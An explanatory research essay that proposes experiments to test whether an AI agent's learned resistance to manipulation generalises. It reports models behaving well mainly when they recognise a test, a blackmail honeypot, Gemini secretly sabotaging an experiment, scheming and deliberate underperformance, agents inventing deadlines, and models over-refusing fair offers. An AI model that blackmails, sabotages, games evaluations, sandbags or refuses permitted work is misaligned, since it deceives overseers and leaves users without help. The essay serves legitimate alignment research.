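A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Lynch and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with being evaluated. The model's blackmail rate in the original honeypot rose from 0% to about 7%. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test, although changing a model's internal activity can also disrupt other things.

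Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two released models that Anthropic had trained on imitation honeypots. Practice on thousands of staged temptations could teach a model to recognise when a situation is staged and behave well in it. Like an agent that reacts to the phrase "final offer", such a model would do well on every honeypot that looked like its training and might do worse in a real situation. The experiment does not establish that this happened, because it did not include a version of Sonnet 4.5 without the honeypot training.

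Lynch and colleagues note that models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, citing a 2025 anti-scheming study by Schoen and colleagues, a collaboration between OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. Scheming means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. According to Jagadeesh and colleagues, the study also showed that models can pursue unwanted goals, for example by underperforming on purpose, while appearing well aligned. A fall in visible misconduct after training could therefore mean either that a model misbehaves less or that it has become better at recognising when it is being watched.

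Recognising a test does not always lead to good behaviour. In the scenario about the disputed experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. A model can also suspect a test without writing it down, so leaving out the runs that mention one does not ensure that the model suspected nothing in the rest.

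Real conversations offer a partial check because they contain fewer signs of staging. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations in the OpenAI study used data from real users, and the model rewarded for good traits did better on 14 of them. Its average gain across the 16 was 3.6 percentage points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The real-user evaluations may have left less room for improvement, or the model may have behaved better when a question looked like a test. Either way, the average gain across all 53 evaluations probably overstates the improvement users would notice.

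## What experiment would show that the aversion generalises?

An experiment could show that the learned aversion generalises if the agent still refused to manipulate in situations where training had never rewarded refusal, including some where refusing lowers its reward. The experimenter would also have to rule out simpler explanations, such as a habit carried over from training or an accurate estimate of the penalty for manipulating. Researchers have used most parts of this experiment separately, but nobody appears to have combined them.

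*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such an experiment. It trained three small open models to act for a user without giving away private facts, such as the user's budget in a rental negotiation. The opponent, a fixed language model, read each reply and tried to work out those facts. The agent's reward was a score for usefulness minus half the leakage, the share of private facts the opponent could recover, weighted by how damaging they were. Leakage from Qwen3-4B fell from 57.7% to 19.0%, while its usefulness rose from 52.5% to 59.5%. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not used in its training, Qwen3-4B kept 86.5% of that reduction in leakage. A Llama model kept 82.5%.

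These transfer ratios are high, but keeping a secret, like staying within a budget, helps the agent whoever the opponent is. Huang and colleagues also trained the models to make decisions despite planted false evidence, and one model's accuracy rose from 51.6% to 80.5%. That part used written material from the same collection for training and testing, with no live opponent. Their main experiments do not include an opponent trained against the finished models.

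### A manipulator that never gives up

In the discussion of Christiano's post on implicit extortion, one participant suggested a test in a gridworld, a simple game on a grid of squares. A manipulator can make both players lose 100, and its target can choose to lose 10 to give the manipulator 100. The participant wanted to see the manipulator succeed in extorting the target, and to learn which algorithms and conditions let the target defend itself.

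To test whether a defence generalises, an experimenter can script a manipulator that punishes each refusal but gives up for good after k refusals in a row. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that pays forever loses 1,000 in discounted reward. An agent that refuses until the manipulator gives up loses 956 when k is 10 and 1,047 when k is 11, so refusing is better in training only up to k = 10. At k = 10 the advantage is only 44, which a noisy learner could easily miss. At k = 5, refusing loses 490, about half as much as paying.

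After training, the experimenter freezes the network and replaces the manipulator with one that never gives up. Over 100 rounds, ignoring discounting, an agent loses 1,000 if it always pays, 10,000 if it always refuses, and 1,450 if it refuses five times and then starts paying.

The first five refusals can't show whether the aversion generalises, because the new manipulator behaves exactly like the old one until then. The sixth demand is the first sign of a change, and the agent needs a memory of earlier rounds to notice it. From then on, each refusal loses the agent 90 more than paying would, so continuing to refuse suggests an aversion to giving in.

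### Aversion or failure to adapt?

The agent might also keep refusing because it never faced a sixth demand in training. To check this, the experimenter can add two machines, a pump and a furnace, with the same payoffs as the manipulator. Each breakdown costs the agent 100, and it can prevent one by paying 10 for maintenance. A green light means the machine will repair itself permanently after five breakdowns in a row, and a red light means it never will. The manipulator also has a light, and green means it gives up after five refusals.

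The agent trains on the pump with both red and green lights, so it learns to pay when the light is red. It trains on the furnace and the manipulator with green lights only. In the test, the furnace and the manipulator show a red light for the first time.

If the agent pays in both cases, it has understood the light and has no aversion strong enough to outweigh the cost. If it refuses in both, it has probably failed to apply what it learned from the pump. If it pays for the furnace but refuses the manipulator, that would be evidence of aversion, because it had the same practice with each and had shown that it could adapt.

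A network trained from scratch would probably not pass this test. The furnace and the manipulator give it the same payoffs on the same schedule, and its reward doesn't depend on what the manipulator gains, so nothing in training would lead it to treat them differently unless one picture happens to be easier to recognise. Swapping the pictures in half the training runs would reveal that. A language model might pass because of what it learned about threats and machines in pretraining. The experimenter should then also test it before the experiment's training, in case it already had the aversion.

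### Six offers that separate the four lessons

The gridworld tests whether the agent still refuses when refusing lowers its reward, but it does not show what the agent is reacting to. To find out, an experimenter can return to the pot of 100, where the agent has a cost of 30, and present two offers in three wordings each. An offer of 25 loses the agent 5, and an offer of 40 gains it 10. Each offer is worded plainly, with the tactic used in training, or with a tactic new to the agent. The trained tactic could be the claim that this is a final offer and everyone else has accepted. The new tactic could present the split as a standard settlement that the agent only has to confirm, an approach that Wang and colleagues' attackers discovered.

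The table shows what each of the four candidate lessons predicts, assuming that the agent accepts an offer unless its lesson gives it a reason to refuse.

| Lesson learned | 25, plain | 25, trained tactic | 25, unseen tactic | 40, plain | 40, trained tactic | 40, unseen tactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare payoffs | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| React to the trained phrases | Accept | Refuse | Accept | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
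| Avoid manipulation in general | Accept | Refuse | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refuse everything | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

If training consists only of bad offers made with the trained tactic, it uses just one of these columns, "25 with the trained tactic", where all four agents refuse. If all six offers were equally common, the agents would average 5, 1.67, 0.83 and 0, in the order of the table.

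The plain offer of 25 and the offer of 40 with an unseen tactic are enough to tell the four lessons apart. An agent that compares payoffs refuses the 25 and accepts the 40, while one that avoids manipulation does the reverse. One that reacts to phrases accepts both, and one that refuses everything refuses both. The other four offers help identify agents that follow a mixture of lessons.

Suppose the trained agent refuses the offer of 40 in 5% of games with plain wording, 60% with the trained tactic and 20% with an unseen one. The trained tactic adds 55 percentage points and the unseen tactic adds 15, so about 27% of the reaction carries over to the unseen tactic. The experimenter would subtract the corresponding differences for the untrained agent from these figures before drawing a conclusion.

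Designers may not want the aversion shown in the table, since it makes the agent turn down a gain of 10 because of how the other side talks. A more sensible agent would ignore the pressure and take the 40, but its choices would then match those of an agent that only compares payoffs, so the six offers cannot reveal this milder aversion. The manipulator with the red light can reveal it, because paying is the better choice there and an agent that only compares payoffs will pay.

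False claims about the price, such as the story of swapped shares that some of Wang and colleagues' attackers used, need a separate test. An agent that believed such a claim and accepted could still be comparing payoffs, but with the wrong numbers. The unseen tactics should also differ in more than tone, unlike the begging and insults of Liu and colleagues' sellers. It would be better to use about 20 of them, because a single tactic might be unusually weak or strong.

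### Comparison agents

The experimenter has to give every test to a copy of the agent that was not trained against the adversary, because some models already resist manipulation. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested language models as customers in a simulated market, where businesses used six manipulation tactics in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no susceptibility to any of them. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-2507 paid more to businesses that appealed to authority or claimed to be popular. If Sonnet 4.5 resisted these tactics after training against a scripted adversary, its resistance would not be evidence that the training had any effect.

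Another group of agents should train for the same number of games with a fair partner that makes good and bad offers in plain wording. These agents would learn the game and the value of a deal without encountering manipulation. If they refuse a manipulative offer of 25 as often as the agents trained against the adversary do, then training with manipulation did not make refusal more likely.

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) is a good model for a further control. Singh trained Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a quarter of the episodes, the model's instructions began with a persona that urged it to ignore morality. One group earned extra reward when another language model approved of its moral reasoning. A control group was given personas equally often but received random rewards from the same range.

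Singh then tested the models on 205 written dilemmas, with five runs per condition, and measured how much worse their choices became when given a persona. On a scale from 0 to 1, the untrained model's choices worsened by 0.175, the random-reward group's by 0.168 and the moral-reward group's by 0.030. Exposure to the attacks was therefore not enough to produce resistance. The random-reward group trained for 127 episodes and the moral-reward group for 95, so less training does not explain the random-reward group's weaker resistance.

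Singh also held two characters from *Game of Thrones* out of training, and the only fictional role used in training was a generic one. The table shows how unethical the models' choices were under each role (lower is better). The last column comes from an earlier test on 30 dilemmas, using a model trained with the same kind of reward but without personas.

| Role given to the model | Untrained | Moral reward, with personas in training | Moral reward, without personas in training |
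|---|---|---|---|
| Generic fictional role | 0.298 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Varys | 0.280 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| Cersei | 0.322 | 0.151 | 0.175 |

The model that met personas resisted the named characters less than the generic role, and the model that had met none showed much the same pattern. The named characters may simply be harder to resist, and practice with the generic role may have contributed little. From the first model alone, one might conclude that resistance to the generic role carried over partially to the named characters, so the experiment needs a control group that trains without the adversary.

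### Checks for over-refusal and test awareness

The experimenter should report how often each agent refuses plain offers of 40 and 50, alongside its resistance. Huang and colleagues scored usefulness separately from leakage for a similar reason. When they trained a model on writing stories, its overall reward for protecting the user rose while its usefulness fell, which suggests it was leaking less by giving uninformative replies. The experimenter should also test the agent on tasks unrelated to bargaining. In Singh's experiment, moral training lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary ethical questions from 78% to about 67%, because the model changed its answers.

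To check for test awareness, the experiment should present each offer in two versions with the same gains and losses, such as a bare game with a pot of 100 and an ordinary purchase in a long email exchange. If the agent resists in the game but gives in over email, it may have learned to behave well in tests. Or it may not have recognised the same choice in a new form, so the untrained agent and the agent trained with a fair partner should see both versions too.

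With an open model, the experimenter can also suppress the internal activity linked to recognising a test, as researchers did with Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail honeypot. Suppressing an unrelated pattern of the same size would show whether any such disturbance makes the agent give in. This comparison should exclude messages in which an opponent claims to be running a test, because that claim is itself the manipulation.

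### An attacker with a stated budget

Next, the experimenter freezes the agents and searches for attacks on each group separately. Wang and colleagues' limit of 60 sets of instructions, at 20 games each, would come to 1,200 games per agent. The experimenter should also state which model plays the attacker and whether it can see the agent's private reasoning, since either could matter more than the number of attempts.

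The winner's score in the search will overstate its true success rate. Suppose that all 60 sets of instructions really succeed 5% of the time. There is still about a 60% chance that at least one succeeds in four or more of its 20 games, an apparent rate of at least 20%. The experimenter therefore has to retest the winner in new games.

Repeating the search with ten times the budget would show whether the agent is robust or the first search was too short. Wang and colleagues propose going further in future work by alternating between training the agent and searching for a new attacker, and measuring the agent's losses after each round.

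An attacker that seeks profit will not look for cases where the agent refuses too often, so the experimenter should also train a separate attacker that earns reward whenever the agent turns down an offer of 40.

### Giving the agent a reason to manipulate

The experimenter can test whether the agent refrains from manipulating others by letting it make the offers. Suppose its partner also has a cost of 30 and normally insists on 40, but accepts 25 when told that the offer is about to expire. An honest agent keeps 60, for a surplus of 30, while one that invents a deadline keeps 75, for a surplus of 45.

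The agent's instructions would state that there is no deadline and no other bidder, so the experimenter could count any claim of either as false without judging tone. They would also state that this partner tends to give in when hurried. Otherwise the agent might stay honest only because it did not know that lying would help. In a second version, the partner would always insist on 40, which would show how often the agent makes false claims when it gains nothing from them.

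This test cannot detect an improvement if the untrained model hardly ever lies. Huang and colleagues checked whether their models had begun to lie instead of leaking facts. They examined 500 replies from each model before and after training and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%, with similar rates before and after. This is reassuring about side effects, but such low rates leave little room to show that training made the models more honest.

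### How many games, opponents and training runs?

A language model can play thousands of games overnight, but games against the same opponent tend to go the same way, so the number of games makes results look more certain than they are. In Wang and colleagues' bargaining experiment, the optimised attacker earned exactly 65 from GPT-OSS-120B in all 20 games. The last 19 games added almost nothing to the first, and all 20 were evidence about only one attacker.

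What an experimenter wants to know is whether the training method works and whether the resistance holds against opponents in general. The independent units are therefore training runs, each started from a different random seed, and opponents. Roughly,

variance of the average = (variance between runs ÷ number of runs) + (variance between opponents ÷ number of opponents) + (variance between games ÷ total number of games)

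Suppose refusal rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between runs and another 10 between opponents, and an experimenter tests five runs against four opponents, with 300 games for each pair. If the agents refuse about half the time, treating all 6,000 games as independent gives a standard error of 0.6 points. Including the variation between runs and opponents raises it to 6.7. Playing ten times as many games for each pair would barely change that, but testing ten runs against 20 opponents, with only 20 games for each pair, would reduce it to about 4.

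Studies often have far fewer runs. *RPM* (2022), a study of how well agents cope with unfamiliar players, used three seeds for its own method and four for the methods it was compared with. With three runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations each side of the average. Huang and colleagues also used three, and the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's leakage was 5.25 points, so the interval around the 19% average runs from about 6% to 32%. The whole interval is well below the original 57.7%, but it is too wide to detect a modest improvement.

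Agreement between runs can also be misleading. Singh's five runs gave almost identical averages over the 205 dilemmas, so the test statistic for the difference between the moral-reward group and the untrained model was 53. Singh warns that this mostly shows the training is reproducible. Scores on individual dilemmas varied much more, with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.30, compared with an average improvement of 0.145. Singh therefore prefers a test that compares scores across dilemmas, which gave a p-value of 0.003 against the random-reward group.

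Perfect records need particular care. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that never gives in during 20 games could therefore still give in about one time in seven. Playing 300 games without giving in lowers that upper limit to 1%, but only for the opponent it played. If we want to know what share of opponents can beat the agent, each opponent counts as one trial, so an agent that withstands 20 opponents could still lose to 14% of similar ones.

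### How existing contests hold out partners

Melting Pot, a collection of small multiplayer games from DeepMind, uses a similar separation between training and test opponents. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues let agents train in each game for any length of time, but never with the players used in the test. During the test, the agents play the same game with those unfamiliar players and can't learn any further. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that agents should already know the game so that the test isolates their ability to deal with new individuals.

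Leibo and colleagues tested agents in about 85 such scenarios across 21 games and found that high training scores often did not carry over. In two coordination games, agents trained for the group's total reward did about as well in training as agents trained for their own. With unfamiliar players, the group-reward agents' scores were closer to those of an agent that moved at random. They had practised only with cooperative partners, so uncooperative players could exploit them. An agent trained against a script that always gives up after five refusals could have a similar weakness.

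Leibo and colleagues also trained agents directly on each test scenario to show what score was achievable. A bargaining experiment could likewise train a second group against the tactics withheld from the main group. If the second group also did badly, the tactics might be too hard for the model, and the main group's failure would be weaker evidence about generalisation. This comparison is only a rough guide, though, because in some of Leibo and colleagues' games the agents trained on the test scenarios did worse than agents that had never seen the test players.

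The Concordia contest applied this approach to language models in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 teams wrote software that guided the same small model, Gemma 2, through negotiations, strikes and other social situations. Teams could practise on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested their agents on 14 hidden ones with new partners. The average score was 0.426 out of a theoretical maximum of 1. Only five agents did clearly better than a simple agent designed to act rationally.

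Several teams reported much higher scores in practice than in the final test, which Smith and colleagues think may be due to overfitting. But the hidden scenarios also changed the time, the place and the number of players, so we can't attribute the drop to the new partners alone. The six offers avoid this problem because the price and the wording change independently. The published standard error of 0.005 is very small for a test with 14 scenarios, since average scores varied widely across them and approached 0.9 in one.

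An agent can score well with hidden partners without having the intended trait. An earlier contest used Melting Pot to measure cooperation, with 23 teams and 51 hidden scenarios. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the top entries were more likely to score well where cooperation was not needed, and that some lower-scoring agents were better at cooperating. According to the organisers, the winner had used hand-written rules tailored to particular games. An average over the six offers would have the same weakness, because an agent that only compares payoffs gets the highest possible score. The experimenter has to look at which offers the agent refuses instead.

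### Results that would count against generalisation

The experimenter should decide before the test which results would count as failures. The main ones are:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| With unseen tactics, the agent refuses 25 no more often than agents trained with a fair partner | Practice against the adversary added nothing |
| The agent refuses 40 with the trained tactic and accepts it with unseen ones | It reacts to familiar phrases |
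| It refuses the plain offer of 40 | It refuses too much |
| It refuses to pay for both the manipulator and the furnace when their lights are red | It failed to adapt |
| A new attacker beats it as easily as it beats the untrained agent | Its resistance covers only tactics like those in training |
| It resists in the bare game and gives in over email | It responds to signs of a test, or fails to recognise the same choice |
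| It invents deadlines as often as agents trained with a fair partner | It has not learned to refrain from manipulation |

Some of these failures rule out more than others. An agent that invents deadlines may still have a general resistance to other people's manipulation. If a new attacker beats the trained agent, but only after a search ten times as long as the one that beat the untrained agent, that would mean the resistance is real but limited. Refusing the plain 40 is more serious, because it makes every other refusal hard to interpret.

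An experimenter could also set a threshold for the transfer ratio, such as 0.5. A 95% interval entirely below 0.5 would then count against generalisation, and one entirely above it would count in favour. An interval from 0.1 to 0.9 would mean the experimenter needed more opponents or more training runs.
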